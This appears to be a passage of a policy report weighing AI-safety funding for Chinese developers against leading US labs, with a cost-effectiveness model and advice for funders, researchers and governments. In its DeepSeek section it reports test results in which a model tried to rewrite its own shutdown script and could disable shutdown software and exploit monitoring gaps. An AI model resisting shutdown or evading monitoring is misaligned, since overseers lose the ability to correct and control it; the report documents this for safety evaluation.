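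None of this is evidence for funding work in China, because the result depends on an adoption gain four times as large as the leaders', and nobody has measured either gain. Raising the risk share from 0.05 to 0.4 multiplies the benefit of Chinese work by eight, but replacing an ordinary dialogue with the best one imaginable multiplies it by 30. A funder with an afternoon for research should probably spend it finding out who will attend the dialogue rather than refining the risk share.

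### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the options as independent, but one can change the value of another. If strict enforcement annoyed Chinese partners enough to cut the adoption gain from 0.02 to 0.015, the benefit of Chinese work would fall from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A philanthropic funder can almost ignore this loss, since its $10 million has only a 2 per cent chance of causing the enforcement, but a government that imposes the controls itself bears all of it. Options can also make each other more valuable. For example, a law that made the leaders spend extra lead time on safety would raise u, which would increase the value of the controls.

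Returns also diminish. Suppose the first $5 million in China funds the best opportunities and has an adoption gain of 0.016, while the next $5 million adds only 0.004. The first $5 million is then worth 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the second 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If returns to work on the leaders stay constant, each $5 million spent there is worth 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The best choice is then to spend $5 million on each, for a total of 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than either option gives by itself.

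Errors in the inputs are likely to be in the same direction. Someone who has many friends in Chinese laboratories may overrate both how much improved practice would help and how willing companies are to adopt it. A sceptic can just as easily underrate both. If f and a are each 50 per cent too high, the estimate is 2.25 times too high, and the true figure for work in China is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. It helps to have different people estimate each input and to combine the estimates only at the end.

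R, the chance of catastrophe, multiplies the benefit of every option, so the ranking is the same whether R is 1 or 20 per cent, as long as harm is small. But if R is 1 per cent and the harm doesn't shrink with it, a harm of only 0.075 × 10⁻⁵ is enough to put work in China below work on the leaders. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely therefore have more reason to worry about side effects.

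### Published ways of ranking the work

Many philanthropic funders rank causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In the careful version, scale is the good from solving one per cent of a problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does. The formula above estimates the same thing for a particular project rather than a whole field.

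Applying the careful version here shows why people argue about it. Comparing the $1.6 million for the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the $110 million for work that mostly concerns the leaders makes the dialogues about 69 times as neglected. The leaders' risk share is 3.5 times as large, so to match the formula's result, a one per cent increase in resources would have to solve about a seventeenth as much of the problem in China as among the leaders. That might be true, given how hard Chinese companies are to reach. But the figure of 69 compares one organisation with a whole field. Comparing the dialogues with the handful of people training to audit American developers would make the two kinds of work look about equally neglected.

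Critics also say that the factors overlap in casual use, so people count one fact several times. A field with little money scores well for neglectedness, for scale because the problem remains unsolved, and perhaps for tractability because nobody has tried the easy things. The method also assumes that returns fall smoothly as money comes in, but a shared evaluation may achieve nothing until both countries have a trusted tester, and a great deal after that. Low spending can also be a bad sign, if experienced funders considered the field and decided against it.

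*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to decide how cost-effective a grant must be before a funder accepts it. It rates randomised trials as impossible and Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed, as even less feasible. It gives a "maybe" to direct estimates of risk reduction like the ones above, which take effort, and to comparisons of projects' relative value, which are easier. A relative comparison is usually enough for choosing between China and the leaders, because R cancels out.

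Expert surveys help with some of the inputs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged that five of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes even if the world took pragmatic precautions. Two of the five are close to the subject here: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The others were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, so the experts used "catastrophic" more broadly than a funder worried about pandemics or loss of control would. More than 270 experts contributed, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and they gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting. But they ranked only the dangers, and their ranking doesn't show whether $10 million would reduce the danger of cyberattacks more in Beijing or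 in San Francisco.

An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), asked 92 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. Their answers could help someone choose which practices to include in f, but can't show how likely a company is to adopt them.

Economists have mostly asked how much to spend in total. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, and spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. By the same reasoning, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ is worth $600 to each person, or about $200 billion across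 340 million Americans. The project costs $10 million. All three options pass this test thousands of times over, as would many much worse projects. The test therefore supports a larger budget but doesn't help decide how to divide it.

### Advice for a funder

A funder is usually most uncertain about the adoption gain, and a small grant can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the adoption gain of a Chinese programme is equally likely to be 0.04 or zero. The average is 0.02, so committing the whole $10 million to the programme yields 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, as before. Now suppose the funder first spends $1 million on a trial whose only benefit is to show which figure is right. If the programme works, the other $9 million goes to China and yields 10.8 × 10⁻⁵. If it doesn't, the money goes to the leaders and yields 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The average is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost a third more than without the trial.

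Trials can mislead, but the one in this example is still worthwhile if it's right more than about two-thirds of the time. A trial won't be that accurate if it only measures whether participants enjoyed the meeting, but it might be if it measures whether a company changed its release process.

Three trials described earlier would fit. A British and a Chinese institute could run the parallel cyber test for up to about $540,000. Somebody could test the biology skills of a published Chinese model for about $100,000. Two meetings with people who control releases would cost $600,000. The total is about $1.24 million, and within 18 months the funder would know whether Chinese developers turn up and whether they act on what they learn.

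A large grant is better when waiting would lose the opportunity or when a small version can't work. Funding work on a clause in a Chinese AI law is useless after officials have settled the text. Illinois needs auditors by 2028, and people who hope to become auditors won't leave their jobs for a three-month trial. A large grant also makes sense when the evidence is already good, because funders would spend money on a trial and learn little.

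A funder with no strong opinion on where danger begins could put about $1.25 million into trials in China and $4 million into well-defined openings at the leading developers, and hold the rest in reserve until mid-2027. A funder who firmly holds the threshold view could reasonably commit some of the reserve to China now. For one who firmly holds the leader-first view, the trials are still cheap enough to run, mostly because that view might be wrong.

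### Advice for a researcher

For a researcher, the adoption gain *a* depends more on the person than on the field. Someone who speaks Mandarin, has published with a Chinese group and can get a reply from a laboratory's safety staff may easily have an adoption gain ten times a stranger's. Such people are rare, so they should usually work on Chinese practice unless they firmly hold the leader-first view.

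For everyone else, preparation time matters a lot. Suppose a researcher is planning the next six years and would need two of them to learn the language and make contacts. That leaves two thirds of the time for useful work, so for the two choices to be equal, the adoption gain during those four years would have to be 5.25 times what the researcher could achieve at the leaders, instead of 3.5 times.

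A researcher can also try a short project before choosing. They could spend three months removing the safeguards from a published Chinese model and measuring its biology capabilities, or making a monitoring method work on open weights. Both projects would be useful on either view, and would show whether anyone at the developer replies to the researcher's emails. If nobody has replied after two or three such projects, moving to Beijing is unlikely to help. These projects would also keep their value if relations between the two governments worsened, while a career built on joint visits might not.

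### Advice for a government

A government can change its own rules without winning a grant competition, so its a for compute controls is close to 1 instead of 0.02. Strict enforcement would then be worth 270 × 10⁻⁵ in the starting example. For the same reason, a law that brought the leaders up to the better practice assumed above would be worth 1,050 × 10⁻⁵. The law would be worth more than the controls even on the threshold view, at 750 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 450 × 10⁻⁵.

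Those figures for the law are too high, because the leading developers already do much of what the state laws require. If a federal law delivered only a third of the improvement, it would still be worth more than strict enforcement in the starting example (350 against 270), but less on the threshold view (250 against 450). Washington can also choose both options.

In talks with China, governments should aim for narrow agreements. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the two presidents were on anything broader when they met in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open. In September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set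 up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials should therefore choose work that could continue if a tariff dispute broke out suddenly.

The most useful subject for safety practice is how to assess advanced models before deployment, and it is already on the U.S.-China agenda, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In a related opinion piece for the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Officials could start small, with a list of tests that both countries expect before anyone publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills.

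玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, says the governments need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when someone fails to report. After a conversation with one of California's senators, the account also suggests that the state could move first. California already requires critical incidents to be reported within 15 days, so its officials could at least explain to their Chinese counterparts how they define one. Much less would be at stake than in a meeting between treasuries.

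Talks can be worth holding even when they change nobody's practice. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The formula leaves out this benefit, which would mostly be better estimates of s and a. But if Chinese engineers conclude that the Americans came to collect intelligence, they will stop answering questions.

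Britain has little influence over chips, so its best opportunities are shared evaluations and test design. It should be more willing than the United States to try a joint test with a Chinese institute, since it has less to lose if the test fails and more credibility as a neutral partner if it works.

### Telling a real change from a promise

DeepSeek provided a good test case on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will examine each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, it will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models, then assign a level.

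- At L1, the model is weaker than the best downloadable model, and DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- At L2, it matches or beats the best downloadable model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must check it against red lines, reduce the risks, test it with the guardrails off, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee.
- At L3, it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines.

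This is much more specific than the pledge DeepSeek signed in 2024. Approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will test every model without the filters that run on its own servers, which downloaders don't receive, before it publishes the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them.

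The policy also has weaknesses. The levels depend on what competitors have done. If another company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker one as L1 and skip the red-line analysis, even though releasing it would add a second dangerous model. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and hasn't promised to publish the analysis of its safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members and may invite outside experts, but *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that its members come from management, product and operations as well as safety and legal teams. Some of them will want the launch to go ahead. 刘 also warns that nobody yet knows whether companies will enforce such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

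The document is much weaker evidence than a costly action, such as withholding a model that customers want. Suppose the funder thought there was a 30 per cent chance that DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model. Suppose also that a sincere company would publish a policy promising this 80 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 50 per cent of the time, since the publicity is good and regulators are watching. Publication then raises the chance to 41 per cent. If DeepSeek later delays or withholds a model that customers want, which a sincere company might do half of the time and an insincere one only 5 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 87 per cent.

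A funder can ask a few questions to check whether a company's practice has really changed. Would the new rule have stopped any model the company already released? Did the company finish its tests before launch, when it could still change its plans? Can an outsider with the same weights get similar test results? Did anyone lose time or money because of the change? DeepSeek's policy makes some of this easy to check, because each future model card must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish.

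Outside tests give a baseline for comparison. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. The policy will have changed little beyond paperwork if the next model does no better with its guardrails off.

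The whole industry also has a baseline. The count of 857 Chinese model releases covered nine companies, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only nine of the 31 releases with published results had them at or before launch, which is 1.1 per cent of all releases. Results published later can't have helped an outsider object before the weights were public. A rise in the 1.1 per cent figure might at first show only that companies have become more open about their testing.

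### Signs that should change the allocation

The dates in the table are deadlines for looking again. An event that comes earlier should change the numbers earlier.

| By | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | After the G20 meeting in Florida, a joint text says which AI incidents to report and how soon | Raise a for official talks |
| End of March 2027 | Since the chip-rental deadline on 17 February, Chinese safety staff have cancelled meetings or left joint tests | Cut a for Chinese practice from 0.02 to 0.01 |
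| DeepSeek's next major release | The model card has the promised statement, and outsiders confirm the test results | Stop paying to persuade DeepSeek, and try the companies without a policy |
| End of June 2027 | At least half of the nine companies' new flagship models have safety results on launch day | Move money from encouraging publication to checking the results |
| End of July 2027 | A downloadable model takes over its target in the browser test that Kimi K3 failed | Raise the Chinese share towards 0.4 for cyber risks |
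| End of 2027 | No Chinese developer has reported on loss of control in a way outsiders can check | Cut f for work that relies on official guidance |
| Start of 2028 | Illinois requires audits, but too few independent auditors exist | Move money to the leaders |

The change at the end of March would matter most. With an adoption gain of 0.01, the benefit of Chinese work falls to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ in the starting example, well below both other options. On the threshold view, the benefit would still be 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, more than that of work on the leaders but less than that of controls.

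If Alibaba and Moonshot publish policies like DeepSeek's in the spring without foreign help, that would be a reason to spend less on encouraging such policies. The money should go to whatever the companies still aren't doing, such as monitoring the agents that do their own research.

Announcements about the incident channel deserve little weight by themselves. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, so a routine test message answered within an hour would be better evidence of that habit than another summit statement.

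Funders should write down their own value for each input now, along with what would make them change it. Otherwise, after a year they may have grown fond of the people running a programme and could easily explain away a missed deadline.
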